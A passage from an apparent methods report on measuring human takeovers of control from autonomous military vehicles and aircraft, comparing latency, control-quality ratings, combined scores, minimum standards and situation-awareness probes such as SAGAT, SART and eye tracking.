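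A count of failed transfers can mislead, because a crew that never lets the autonomy drive has no takeovers to miss and its record would appear perfect. Brewer and colleagues don't report how often control passed between soldiers and autonomy, how long the transfers took, how many went wrong or how much of the driving the autonomy did. Their results can't show whether the soldiers were avoiding poor handoffs or just poor autonomous driving.

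The researchers analysed how the crews talked, using transcripts of four gunnery runs. Software counted words about perception, such as "look" and "heard". These made up 6% to 8% of the words in most runs but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Four transcripts are too few to establish a link between these words and performance, though the pattern may merit further study. Word counts also don't show whether anyone said who had control or whether anyone confirmed it, which is what a handoff evaluator most needs from the audio.

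A second experiment followed at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022. Its purpose was to collect data and soldier feedback for decisions about buying the vehicles (Aliotta, 2022, *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*). Eric Hahka, who managed the experiment, said in *Soldiers stress test the robotic combat vehicles* that soldier feedback would be "the foundation" for answering its questions. Soldiers can report that a takeover felt dangerous, but they can't report one they never noticed, so a trial that relies on their feedback also needs the control logs.

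## Do the measures agree, and can one score replace them?

Response times are easy to log, but they probably can't replace the other measures, because a quick takeover isn't necessarily well informed, smooth or successful. Driving researchers usually don't assume that a faster takeover is a better one. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), for example, treats the timeliness and the quality of a takeover as separate aspects of performance. The evidence mostly supports that separation, partly because faster takeovers can be associated with either better or worse quality.

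### Are quick takeovers good ones?

Slow responses may not go with rough flying, even though an operator who responds late has less room and must turn harder. In a driving experiment by Gold and others, drivers with a larger time budget took over later but with lower accelerations (cited in Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018, *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*).

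Both patterns can appear in the same data. Suppose an aircraft drifts towards closed airspace at 10 metres per second, and four operators take over with two different time budgets. As before, each operator needs a sideways acceleration equal to the drift speed divided by twice the time left.

| Time budget (seconds) | Response (seconds) | Time left (seconds) | Acceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
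| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.8 |

Within each time budget, the slower operator has to turn harder, but the two slowest operators across all four takeovers can turn most gently, only because they had the longer budget. A team that pooled these results would wrongly conclude that slow takeovers are better. Teams should therefore relate latency to quality only among takeovers with the same budget, and preferably within the same operator, since some people are habitually both quick and rough.

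Even when the time available for a takeover is fixed, its quality can change while its speed stays the same. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) lists several studies in which the driver's activity before the request affected the quality of the takeover but not its timing. If the same happened at a ground station, response times would not show that operators fly worse after one task, such as sorting images, than after another, such as handling radio traffic.

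### What goes with speed and what goes with quality

The Delft researchers who reviewed takeover times also ran an experiment on this with two colleagues in London. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 drivers each did nine takeovers in a fixed simulator. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each takeover request, the drivers did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. They then had seven seconds to take over and change lanes to avoid a crash scene ahead.

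The researchers tested whether two states of the driver, situation awareness and spare capacity, could explain ten measures of performance. Spare capacity is the driver's ability to handle a task minus the demands of the task. They measured both states with questionnaires and eye tracking. For each measure of performance, they first trained a machine-learning model on only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added awareness, spare capacity or both, and checked how much the prediction error fell.

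| Measure | Fall in error after adding awareness | Fall in error after adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to the first deliberate control input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3.0% (not significant) |
| Maximum steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
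| Maximum acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Maximum deceleration | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

Drivers' awareness was associated with reflex-like responses, while their spare capacity was associated with deliberate responses and gentle use of the controls. The time to press the button and the force of the braking had little in common, which suggests that speed and quality do not reflect a single skill. If they did, the same driver states should explain both. The button press is the easiest of these events to log, but a team that relied on it would learn the least about how people drive afterwards.

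The improvements are modest. Adding spare capacity reduced the typical error in predicting the first deliberate input from 1.31 to 1.15 seconds. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so their answers weren't strictly predictions. Someone who had just braked violently might have rated their own capability lower for that reason. The eye-tracking data included glances during the takeover, so they partly describe the manoeuvre they are supposed to explain. The awareness scores came from self-ratings and gaze rather than from questions with correct answers, so the results don't show what SAGAT scores would have explained.

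Liang and colleagues interpret frequent mirror checks as a sign of low spare capacity, because drivers who checked more also steered, accelerated and braked harder. Naujoks and colleagues' rating method, however, counts changing lanes without checking the mirrors as a driving error. A mirror check can therefore lower a driver's score under one method while avoiding an error under the other. Drivers who checked the mirrors less were more satisfied with their takeovers.

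The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers. They excluded 16 because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button. Excluding these makes sense in a study of what affects ordinary takeovers, but military trials are run to find errors such as an operator steering without having pressed the button.

### The US Army's aviator study

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory collected many measures of handoffs from military pilots. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026; report dated November 2025) describes an experiment with 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

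The pilots did four jobs at once in a desktop simulation. They turned off warning lights, set radios when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. Software estimated their workload from the jobs in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software automated one job or proposed doing so. When it fell below a lower limit, a job could go back to the pilot. The automation was designed to score 80% on most jobs, so handing over everything was not always the best choice.

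Vogl and colleagues varied two features of the design:

- **Handoff method.** In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the pilot decided. In a forced handoff, the software made the transfer and the pilot could not override it.
- **Display.** The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered transfers, and it gave pilots some influence over how the automation decided. The opaque display had only the switches.

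Each pilot worked through all four combinations in 10-minute blocks, in a balanced order. The simulation froze at random moments for SAGAT queries. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
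| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

(The last column is a simple average that the laboratory did not calculate.)

Vogl and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that opaque displays with voluntary handoffs produced the best overall results, including the best awareness, and that transparent displays with forced handoffs produced the worst. They recommend the first combination as the default for Army aviation.

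Pilots scored much higher on comprehension with voluntary handoffs but lower on perception, and both differences were statistically significant. A pilot who has to consider each suggestion may have less time to watch the lights and gauges. The comprehension result also depends on the queries used. The only comprehension query that Vogl and colleagues print was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would remember that, whereas pilots in the forced condition had to notice it. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that voluntary handoffs help pilots understand anything else.

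Vogl and colleagues write that opaque displays improved projection, but in their table the projection scores were 0.21 and 0.36 with opaque displays and 0.72 and 0.54 with transparent ones. Their statistical model for telling the two displays apart agrees with the table. Opaque blocks score higher in that model, and projection has a large negative weight (−2.03), so better projection moves a block's score toward the transparent end. Their example of a projection query was how many seconds remained until the next workload questionnaire, which appeared every 30 seconds, so answering it is closer to timekeeping than to predicting what an aircraft will do.

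The data also give little support to the claim that opaque displays with voluntary handoffs produced the best overall awareness. That combination came first on only one of the ten awareness measures, comprehension. The ten included self-ratings and eye-tracking scores as well as SAGAT. On a simple average of the three SAGAT scores, the combination came third, and the one described as the worst scored almost the same as the best.

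The workload results have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload, mainly because of a coefficient for multitasking efficiency. They reversed its sign so that a higher value would always mean more workload. The reversed values are −0.62 and −0.64 for opaque displays and −0.76 and −0.83 for transparent ones. By that rule, workload was higher with the opaque displays, and pilots multitasked more efficiently with the extra panel on the transparent ones. This was the largest effect among the workload measures, so a mistake in its sign would undermine the advice to hide information from pilots. Only the raw data could show whether the table or the text is wrong.

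The figures reported for the overall significance tests of awareness also don't match the method described. Vogl and colleagues condensed the ten measures into seven components and say they tested the seven together. With 24 people, such a test should have 7 and 17 degrees of freedom, which reflect how many quantities it compares and how much data remains to judge them. They report 1 and 23, the values for a test of a single score, and don't explain how they reduced the seven components to one score. The tests of individual measures don't depend on the overall tests, so the difference in comprehension still stands.

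The study also does not measure how long awareness takes to recover after a handoff. Vogl and colleagues did not tie the freezes to transfers or report response times for transfers. Voluntary handoffs may well preserve comprehension across a change of control, as they write, but showing that would require asking questions at known delays after the change.

The measures in the experiment did not always agree. Pilots rated their own awareness on three scales, and none of the ratings differed significantly between the conditions, even though comprehension scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.85. A team that relied on self-ratings would have missed the difference in comprehension. Perception and comprehension also moved in opposite directions, so even "situation awareness" is too broad to measure with one score.

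### Choosing which measures to keep

If the measures don't agree, collecting all of them may look like the safe choice. The MIT researchers who sorted metrics into five classes argue against this in a companion paper, which the US Army Aberdeen Test Center funded. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, propose five criteria for choosing among metrics. Applied to a handoff trial, they become these questions:

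1. **Can the team afford it in this setting?** Some measures take weeks to analyse, and some work only in a simulator.
2. **What does it add?** Once a team has the switch latency, hands-on latency probably adds little. Control inputs add more, and awareness may explain why those inputs were bad.
3. **Does it measure what its name promises?** Donmez and colleagues cite a study in which about half the participants rated their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had missed.
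4. **Can it detect a difference with the available operators?** A measure that barely changes between designs needs more pilots than most programmes can recruit.
5. **Does collecting it change the task?** A head-mounted eye tracker may be uncomfortable, and a freeze interrupts the takeover that the other measures describe.

Donmez and colleagues recommend judging the set of measures as a whole. The fifth question gives a reason to do so, since a measure that is good by itself can make the others worse.

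They also warn that analysing several correlated measures makes false positives more likely. The increase comes from the number of tests, not the correlation. If two interfaces are identical, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. The chance is usually somewhat lower when the measures are correlated.

### The case for a single score

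A single score needs only one statistical test, which avoids the problem of testing several measures separately. It also gives a ranking, which an official choosing between two interfaces needs anyway. If the team doesn't combine the measures openly, the official may do it privately, giving most weight to whichever result sounded most impressive in the briefing. Averaging can also reduce random error if the measures are noisy readings of the same thing.

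That last condition is the weak point, because speed, awareness and control don't seem to be the same thing. Researchers became interested in combined scores partly because single measures had proved unsatisfactory. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) names three methods that researchers have proposed to avoid relying on one metric: the Take-Over Controllability rating, the Take-Over Performance Score and the Takeover Performance Index.

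### Letting experts do the combining

Naujoks and colleagues, who worked at the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences and BMW, adapted the Take-Over Controllability rating from a procedure for rating ordinary driving. Researchers had used that procedure to study the effects of drugs on drivers. Trained raters watch a video of each takeover, mark every error on a standard sheet and give a rating from 1 (perfect) to 10 (not controllable).

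The raters ask, in order from the worst outcome to the mildest, whether anything uncontrollable happened, whether anyone was in danger, whether the driver made errors, and whether there were small imprecisions. The first "yes" sets the range of the rating. The last column below gives suggested equivalents for the uncrewed aircraft.

| Rating | In a car | In the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A collision, leaving the road or losing control | The aircraft enters the closed airspace |
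| 7 to 9 | A near-crash or another unacceptable risk | The aircraft comes so close that a gust could carry it over the line |
| 4 to 6 | Errors such as braking too late or crossing the lane markings | The operator repeatedly overshoots the safe heading |
| 2 or 3 | Imprecisions such as jerky steering or taking over with one hand | The operator hesitates over which control to use |
| 1 | No fault | No fault |

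This procedure has a big advantage over an average, because a quick response and smooth steering can't make up for a collision. It also works for operators who never respond, because a rater can still see what happened to the aircraft. It separates the two pilots from the earlier example, who had the same peak deviation. Novak would probably get at least a 4 for his oscillation, while Reyes might get a 1 or a 2.

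The rating applies to the whole situation rather than to the driver's skill. If the car leaves so little time that the driver must brake hard, the braking still counts as an error, even if nobody could have done better. This suits a decision about buying a system, because a system that hands over control too late should get a bad rating even when an excellent pilot is flying. Test teams may still find it unfair to the operator.

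Deciding how serious a danger was takes judgement. Naujoks and colleagues see this as a strength because raters can adapt to the scenario, though one team may give an 8 where another gives a 7. They provide training videos to make ratings reproducible, but a military team would have to write its own definitions and test its own raters. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa suits a 10-point scale, because it treats a disagreement between 8 and 9 as less serious than one between 2 and 9. As with the Cooper-Harper scale, the steps between ratings aren't equal, so averages can mislead.

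Even a careful rater can't see what the operator knows. An operator who still trusts the faulty map could receive a rating of 1, so the rating can replace several measures of control but not the awareness questions.

### Letting a formula do it

A team can also calculate a score instead of asking a rater for one. Radlmayr, Ratter and colleagues (2019), in *Take-Overs in Level 3 Automated Driving*, proposed the Take-Over Performance Score for cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. With a calculated score, a team can assess thousands of runs without anyone watching a video, and two teams with the same log and formula will get the same result. To calculate a score, a team usually converts each measure to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up. The choice of scale and the choice of weights can each determine which design scores best.

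Suppose a team compares two takeover interfaces. With the first, called Button, one press gives the operator control at once. The second, called Briefing, shows a short summary of what went wrong before control changes hands. Each interface fails in 3 of 144 takeovers, so the failure rate can't separate them. The team turns the other results into points out of 100:

| Measure | How the team awards points | Button | Briefing |
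|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effective-input latency | 100 at 0 seconds, 0 at 10 seconds | 3.8 seconds: 62 points | 5.6 seconds: 44 points |
| Awareness score 6 seconds after the request | The score times 100 | 0.55: 55 points | 0.75: 75 points |
| Median time to settle | 100 at 0 seconds, 0 at 20 seconds | 12 seconds: 40 points | 10 seconds: 50 points |

An engineer who worries about short time budgets might give latency 60% of the weight and the other two measures 20% each, in which case Button wins 56 points to 51. A colleague who sees no reason to favour any measure might weight all three equally, in which case Briefing wins 56 to 52. If awareness and settling time share the remaining weight equally, Button wins only when latency's weight is above about 45%, and nothing in the data shows whether the right weight is 40% or 50%.

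The team can also reverse the result by changing how it awards points for latency, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose it decides that nobody needs to respond in less than 3 seconds and that 7 seconds is terrible, so it awards 100 points at 3 seconds and none at 7. Button now gets 80 points for latency and Briefing gets 35. With equal weights, Button wins by 58 to 53. Both ways of awarding points sound sensible, and few readers of the final report would check which one the team used.

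A team could weight the measures by how well they predict failures, but with three failures per interface, almost any set of weights would fit. Weights from driving studies would be based on crashes and lane changes, which may have little to do with an aircraft losing navigation.

Correlated measures cause trouble here too. If the team added hands-on latency and switch latency to the formula as separate items, speed would receive three shares of the weight. The Army study has a related problem with gaze. Vogl and colleagues counted frequent looks at the tracking and fuel jobs as good awareness, but counted time spent looking at an automated job as low trust. These measures differ, but a design that encouraged pilots to watch the fuel could raise the awareness score and lower the trust score. In a combined score, the two effects might cancel and hide the change in how pilots worked.

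*Quantifying Take-Over Quality*, a master's thesis at Delft, compares the driver's path with an optimised one and scores safety and comfort separately instead of combining them into a single number. Each score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A safety score of 1 means a crash, and keeping the scores separate prevents a good comfort score from offsetting it. The scores apply only to the scenario for which someone has calculated the best path, which limits their use when the autonomy can fail in many ways.

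### Separate minimum standards

A team can go further and set a minimum standard for each measure, which every interface has to meet. For the same two interfaces, the results might look like this:

| Standard | Button | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of effective inputs come within 8 seconds | 6.9 seconds: pass | 8.8 seconds: fail |
| Awareness is at least 0.60 six seconds after the request | 0.55: fail | 0.75: pass |
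| Median time to settle is no more than 15 seconds | 12 seconds: pass | 10 seconds: pass |
| No more than 5% of takeovers fail | 2.1%: pass | 2.1%: pass |

Neither interface is good enough, although each won under some version of the combined score. The results show that Button needs to give operators more information about what has failed and that Briefing needs to take less time. A short message that appears while the operator already has control might solve both problems.

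Minimum standards are also partly arbitrary, but the team can justify some of them from the needs of the mission. The 8-second limit leaves 2 seconds of the 10-second budget for turning the aircraft, and an engineer can calculate whether that is enough. The awareness standard is harder to justify. The team could set it relative to the scores of operators who have been flying manually throughout. If those operators score 0.80, a standard of 0.60 is three-quarters of their score. Choosing that fraction is still a judgement, but people who understand the mission can debate it more easily than whether awareness should count for 20% or 33% of a total score.

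Standards also reduce the problem of multiple tests. Extra tests produce false positives when a team can claim success on any one of ten measures. If an interface has to pass every test, adding more can't make it easier for a bad interface to pass, but it can make a good one more likely to fail by chance. An interface with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent standards has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Teams should therefore keep the list short by dropping any measure that wouldn't change their decision.

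If several interfaces pass, the team can help the official choose by ranking them on one measure named in advance or on a combined score. A poor choice of weights can do less harm at this stage because every remaining option is acceptable. The team should publish the separate results either way, and if it uses a combined score, it should repeat the ranking with a few other plausible weights. If the winner keeps changing, the trial found no clear winner, and the official can decide on cost or ease of training instead.

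## Do awareness probes disturb or predict performance?

In the last example, the Button interface failed the awareness standard because of its score on SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method. If freezes change how operators behave, or if the score has little to do with how they fly, the team may have rejected Button without good reason.

The team has no standard to settle the matter. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, writes that systems under test often have to maintain or improve awareness, but operational testers have no single method for measuring it. SAGAT is the most popular candidate. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) reports an August 2018 Google Scholar search that returned 1,850 papers for SAGAT, 708 for the self-rating scale SART and 367 for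 SPAM, which asks questions while the task runs. The paper also lists many objections to SAGAT.

### Do freezes interfere with the recovery?

A freeze interrupts the takeover, but that alone doesn't make the answers wrong, because they concern the moment just before the freeze. Endsley found in 1995 that interruptions had only minor effects on SAGAT scores. McGowan and Banbury found in 2004 that people did worse on a task with SAGAT interruptions than without them. De Winter and colleagues contrast these findings, but they could both be true, because the first is about scores and the second about task performance. In the invented trial, a frozen takeover never resumes, so any harm to later flying in that takeover doesn't matter.

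Cueing is a more serious problem. An operator who has once had to say which reading they could no longer trust will probably check the map at the next takeover, whether or not a freeze follows. Random queries and freeze times make it harder to prepare for a particular question, but operators still know it could be asked. Endsley answers the objection that freezes test memory partly by arguing that people who expect queries are likely to remember more. That helps the scores, but operators who expect queries may also behave differently from operators in service.

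### Do freezes test memory instead of awareness?

Unlike Endsley, Gugerty found in 1998 that memories fade during questioning. People forgot the positions of cars within the 14 seconds it took to report them. A team can check for this in the data it already collects. SAGAT queries come in random order, so the team can compare the accuracy of each query when it comes early in a freeze and when it comes late. Lower accuracy on late queries indicates that operators are forgetting.

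Some knowledge may never reach conscious memory. Practised drivers change gear without thinking, and a practised operator might stop a drift without being able to state the heading. Endsley replies that people can often recall information they processed automatically, and that multiple-choice questions make this easier. De Winter and colleagues think both claims need more research.

Blanking the displays causes a different problem when the trial compares displays, because operators don't need to memorise a heading that they can normally read in large figures at any time. Walker and others found in 2009 that SAGAT scores in a planning task fell as the team's means of communication became richer, from voice alone to video and data links. Someone relying on those scores might have chosen voice alone, but the better displays probably held information that people would otherwise have had to remember.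 In the invented trial, a low score on the heading query could therefore mean that the heading is easy to find. The query about which reading to trust is less vulnerable to this problem, since an operator who hasn't realised that the map is wrong has no reason to look for a warning.

Nobody has an answer to the objection that SAGAT can't be used in live flight.

### How well do awareness scores predict performance?

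De Winter and colleagues collected correlations between SAGAT scores and performance. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their correlations and sample sizes.

| Task | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military planning | 20 | 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.85 |
| In-flight emergencies in a simulator | 41 | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Avoiding crashes in a simple driving simulator | 190 | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
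| Air traffic control | 18 | 0.52 | 0.07 to 0.79 |
| Missile control | 42 | Not significant | – |

The driving result is the most convincing, partly because each participant's scores were averages over at least 84 trials. Some of the other high correlations may come from selective reporting, or from comparing two tests of nearly the same thing. For example, McGowan and Banbury found a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT and a test of how well people anticipate hazards, but anticipating hazards is a large part of awareness.

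Pooled results are lower. Bakdash, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a 2021 meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderate.

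Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies compares SAGAT with SPAM on sensitivity (how reliably a measure detects differences between conditions), intrusiveness and prediction of performance, and it favours SAGAT. The number of studies is impressive, but Endsley invented SAGAT. A more recent review of 14 earlier reviews, covering 38 measurement tools, also found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, though it found concerns about SAGAT's usability. Even with more evidence of validity than other measures, SAGAT could still predict performance only weakly.

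A team can't resolve this with its own trial either. If the true correlation is 0.26, a trial with 24 operators has only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. It would need about 114 operators for an 80% chance.

General ability also complicates these correlations, because people with good memories may do well on both the queries and the task. In a 2006 study of 89 people doing air traffic control, Durso and others found that SAGAT added too little to a prediction that already used standard cognitive tests. This is a strong objection to using SAGAT to select operators, but a weaker one to using it to compare displays, because the same operator can try both displays.

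Ending the run at the freeze also prevents the most useful test of prediction, which is whether operators who realise that the map is wrong then fly better in that same takeover. The team can only compare each operator's average awareness score with that operator's flying in other takeovers, which will hide any link that depends on the particular takeover. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that awareness is unimportant, but it does show that a team shouldn't treat a good awareness score as a substitute for good flying.

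### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators without freezing the simulation or blanking the screen. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers with all the displays visible. The team measures the delay before accepting as a sign of workload, then times the answer, on the theory that an operator who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will reply sooner. This addresses the objection that SAGAT penalises people for relying on their displays.

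The method works best when operators have spare time, and they have very little during a takeover. If a question arrives four seconds into the 10-second budget and the operator immediately spends three seconds answering it, half of the remaining time is gone. If the operator instead waits until the aircraft is stable at 16 seconds, the answer describes awareness at that point rather than at four seconds. The operators who are struggling most will tend to wait longest, so the early answers will come mainly from those who are coping.

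A live question can also help the operator. "Which reading can you no longer trust?" suggests that a reading is wrong while the operator still has time to act on the hint. A neutral question, such as "What is your heading?", gives less away, but the answer shows less about whether the operator understands the failure.

*The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) reviewed nine measures for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and proposed a live query technique and a separate questionnaire for its real-time simulations. It stressed that the live technique needs subject-matter experts and proper training, and that both tools needed further validation. In air traffic simulations, an expert can choose questions that fit the traffic at that moment. A takeover that lasts a few seconds is too short for an expert to think of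 a good question, so the team would have to write the questions in advance.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is much cheaper. After a run, operators rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The usual score is

$$SA=U-(D-S)$$

Suppose two operators rate their takeovers on scales from 1 to 7. The first never notices that the map is wrong, finds the takeover easy and rates it U = 6, D = 3 and S = 5. The second realises that the map is wrong, has to work out the aircraft's position from other readings, and rates the takeover U = 4, D = 6 and S = 6. The first operator scores 8 and the second scores 4, although only the second knows that the map is wrong.

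SART nevertheless did better than SAGAT in one simulator experiment, reported in Hueting's (2013) bachelor's thesis, *Retrieving vehicle control after automation*. Drivers had to take over in a critical situation, and only SART correlated with how critical the situation was and with the number of successful takeovers. Beukel and Voort (2013) also studied time-critical takeovers in a simulator and report that one of their measures did not show the expected effect of awareness on success. The two studies are similar enough that they may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

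SART's success in the thesis is less impressive than it looks. Its formula subtracts demand, and a shorter time budget makes a takeover more demanding, so some correlation with criticality is built in. Drivers who rate themselves after a crash may also conclude from the crash that they hadn't understood the situation.

However, people can sometimes judge what they know reasonably well. In *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, McAnally, Morris and Best (2017) asked novices to spot changes in displays, some of them tactical. In the first experiment, the novices missed some changes, but their confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well. They were judging one specific answer, which is probably easier than rating their overall awareness. A team could add "How sure are you?" to each SAGAT query to distinguish operators who are certain of a wrong answer from those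 who are guessing, since the two need different kinds of help.

Still, self-ratings can miss differences that SAGAT detects, as they did in the US Army aviator study, so a team that can ask questions with known answers shouldn't use SART instead.

### Watching where operators look

An eye tracker records continuously without interrupting the operator. De Winter and colleagues argue that gaze can measure awareness if testers compare it with what was happening at the time. Frequent glances could mean that an operator is following events closely or is distracted, depending on whether there was anything relevant to see.

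They tested the idea on 86 engineering students, who each watched seven 90-second videos of six moving dials. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The gaze score was the share of crossings for which a student looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew where each pointer had been. The freeze-probe score was the share of the 42 dials for which they drew the pointer on the correct side of the threshold.

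| Comparison with task performance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gaze score, for each student | 0.78 |
| Gaze, for each threshold crossing | 0.31 |
| Freeze-probe score, for each student | 0.20 |

Gaze predicts performance much better than the freeze probe does, but the comparison favours gaze. The gaze score covers the same one-second windows as the performance score, whereas the freeze probe covered the end of the video, when the task was already over. It is also hard to respond to a dial without looking at it.

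The gaze score also rests on far more data, with about 600 crossings per student compared with 42 dials. Students averaged 57.7% on the freeze probe, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With 42 answers each, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual figure was 8.6, so nearly four-fifths of the variance could be noise. A standard correction for that noise would raise the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.43. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the experiment is evidence of a poor freeze-probe test more than of a poor method. The students might also have remembered more if the dials had meant something, as de Winter and colleagues acknowledge. They seemed to know how little they remembered, since they rated their confidence at only 4.1 out of 10.

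A gaze score can rank operators well and still be unreliable for any one crossing. Students failed to press the space bar in 39% of the roughly 34,000 cases where they looked at the right dial. They also responded to 28% of the crossings they hadn't looked at, perhaps through peripheral vision or a lucky press, since crossings came about once a second.

Driving researchers have long known that people can look at a hazard and fail to see it. In the invented trial, an operator who keeps looking at the map may be checking whether it is wrong or steering by it. Gaze is more convincing as evidence that an operator is unaware of something than as evidence that they are aware of it. An operator who never looks at the navigation warning before turning, and hasn't heard about the failure in another way, probably doesn't know what failed. A useful gaze score would therefore be the share of takeovers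 in which the operator looked at every display needed for the decision before the first effective input.

### Testing for intrusion within the trial

A team can test whether its own probes disturb operators, without relying on earlier studies, by probing only some transfers and comparing how well operators fly with and without the probes.

For live questions, the design is simple. Each of the 24 operators does 12 takeovers, and the software picks six at random for a question. Neither the operator nor the staff running the trial should know which six. The team then compares a control measure that exists for every run, such as RMS heading error over the 30 seconds after the request. For each operator, it subtracts the average without questions from the average with them, and then calculates a 95% interval for the mean of those differences:

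$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the operators' differences, n is the number of operators, and t is about 2.07 when n is 24. Suppose 24 operators have an average error of 8.0 degrees without a question and 9.4 degrees with one, and s is 2.5 degrees. The difference is 1.4 degrees, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.5 degrees, so the questions made the flying worse.

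Even if the interval had included zero, the team couldn't claim that the questions were harmless. It should decide beforehand how much disturbance it can accept, for example 1 degree, and claim that the disturbance is acceptable only if the whole interval lies below that limit. With 24 operators, the interval extends 1.06 degrees either side of the mean, so the trial couldn't meet this standard even if the observed difference were zero. With 48 operators, the interval would extend about 0.73 degrees, and the trial could meet the standard if the observed difference were less than about 0.27 degrees. Many claims that a probe "had no significant effect" probably come from trials that were too small to detect one.

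Freezes need a different comparison, because a frozen takeover has no later flying to score. The team can check whether the prospect of a freeze changes how operators handle the takeovers that run to the end. Each operator does six takeovers in a block where half of them freeze, and six in a block where the team promises that none will. The team then compares the 72 unfrozen takeovers from the first kind of block with the 144 from the second. This design makes the recovery curve less precise, because it leaves nine freezes at each of the eight delays instead of 18.

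To detect cueing, half of the operators should start with the block without freezes and shouldn't see or practise the queries until they have finished it. Comparing the two groups' first blocks then shows whether knowing about the queries changes how operators fly or where they look. With 12 operators in each group, this comparison will reliably detect only a large effect, of about 1.2 standard deviations. But if operators who know about the queries check the map twice as often, the scores probably overestimate how aware operators would be in service.

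### Choosing a probe for the setting

In a simulator, SAGAT is the best way to find out what operators understand during a takeover. The team can check the answers against the truth, and the questions can't slow the takeover if the run ends at the freeze. The team should also record gaze and run enough takeovers without a freeze to score the flying. When the trial compares displays that hold a lot of information for the operator, live questions during quiet monitoring can show whether people find that information quickly.

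In a live vehicle, the team should rely on gaze and control inputs during the transfer and save its questions until the vehicle is safe. Vibration, changing light and eyewear can interfere with eye tracking outdoors, so the team should test it in the real cockpit or vehicle first. Live questions can work before a transfer or well after it, especially for a slow ground robot that can stop and wait. SART can record how demanding the takeover felt, but the team shouldn't report it as a measure of what the operator knew.

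Trial teams should not question the operator during a transfer of under ten seconds. A simulator team can use the recovery curve instead. A live team can take that curve from the simulator and check whether the same operators look at the same displays, in the same order and at about the same times, in the real vehicle. If they don't, the simulator's recovery time may not apply there. A live team can't get the curve by questioning operators afterwards, because an operator who understands the failure a minute later may not have understood it at six seconds.

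## Do scripted transfers show how operators behave when surprised?

The invented trial gets its precision from having each operator take over 12 times. But operators who have had several takeovers expect another, and only 24 of the 288 takeovers are an operator's first. Takeovers in the trial come about once every 15 minutes, which is 200 times the rate assumed earlier for service.

Repeating scripted transfers gives operators practice and lets them prepare, for example by keeping a hand near the stick. They also learn that the autonomy fails every quarter of an hour and stop relying on it, whereas an operator in service may have watched it work for weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which could be due to practice, expectation or lower trust.

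Test teams still have good reasons to repeat transfers. If each operator tries both displays in the same wind and with the same drift, differences between people largely cancel out. *A Short Guide to Experimental Design and Analysis for Engineers* makes the general point that an experiment can establish cause and effect only if its conditions isolate the factor under study. Expecting a takeover can also be realistic. The test pilot in a VENOM F-16 is there to watch the agent, and a crew flying towards known jamming will have heard that navigation may fail. For them, a trial in which operators expect to take over is a fair test.

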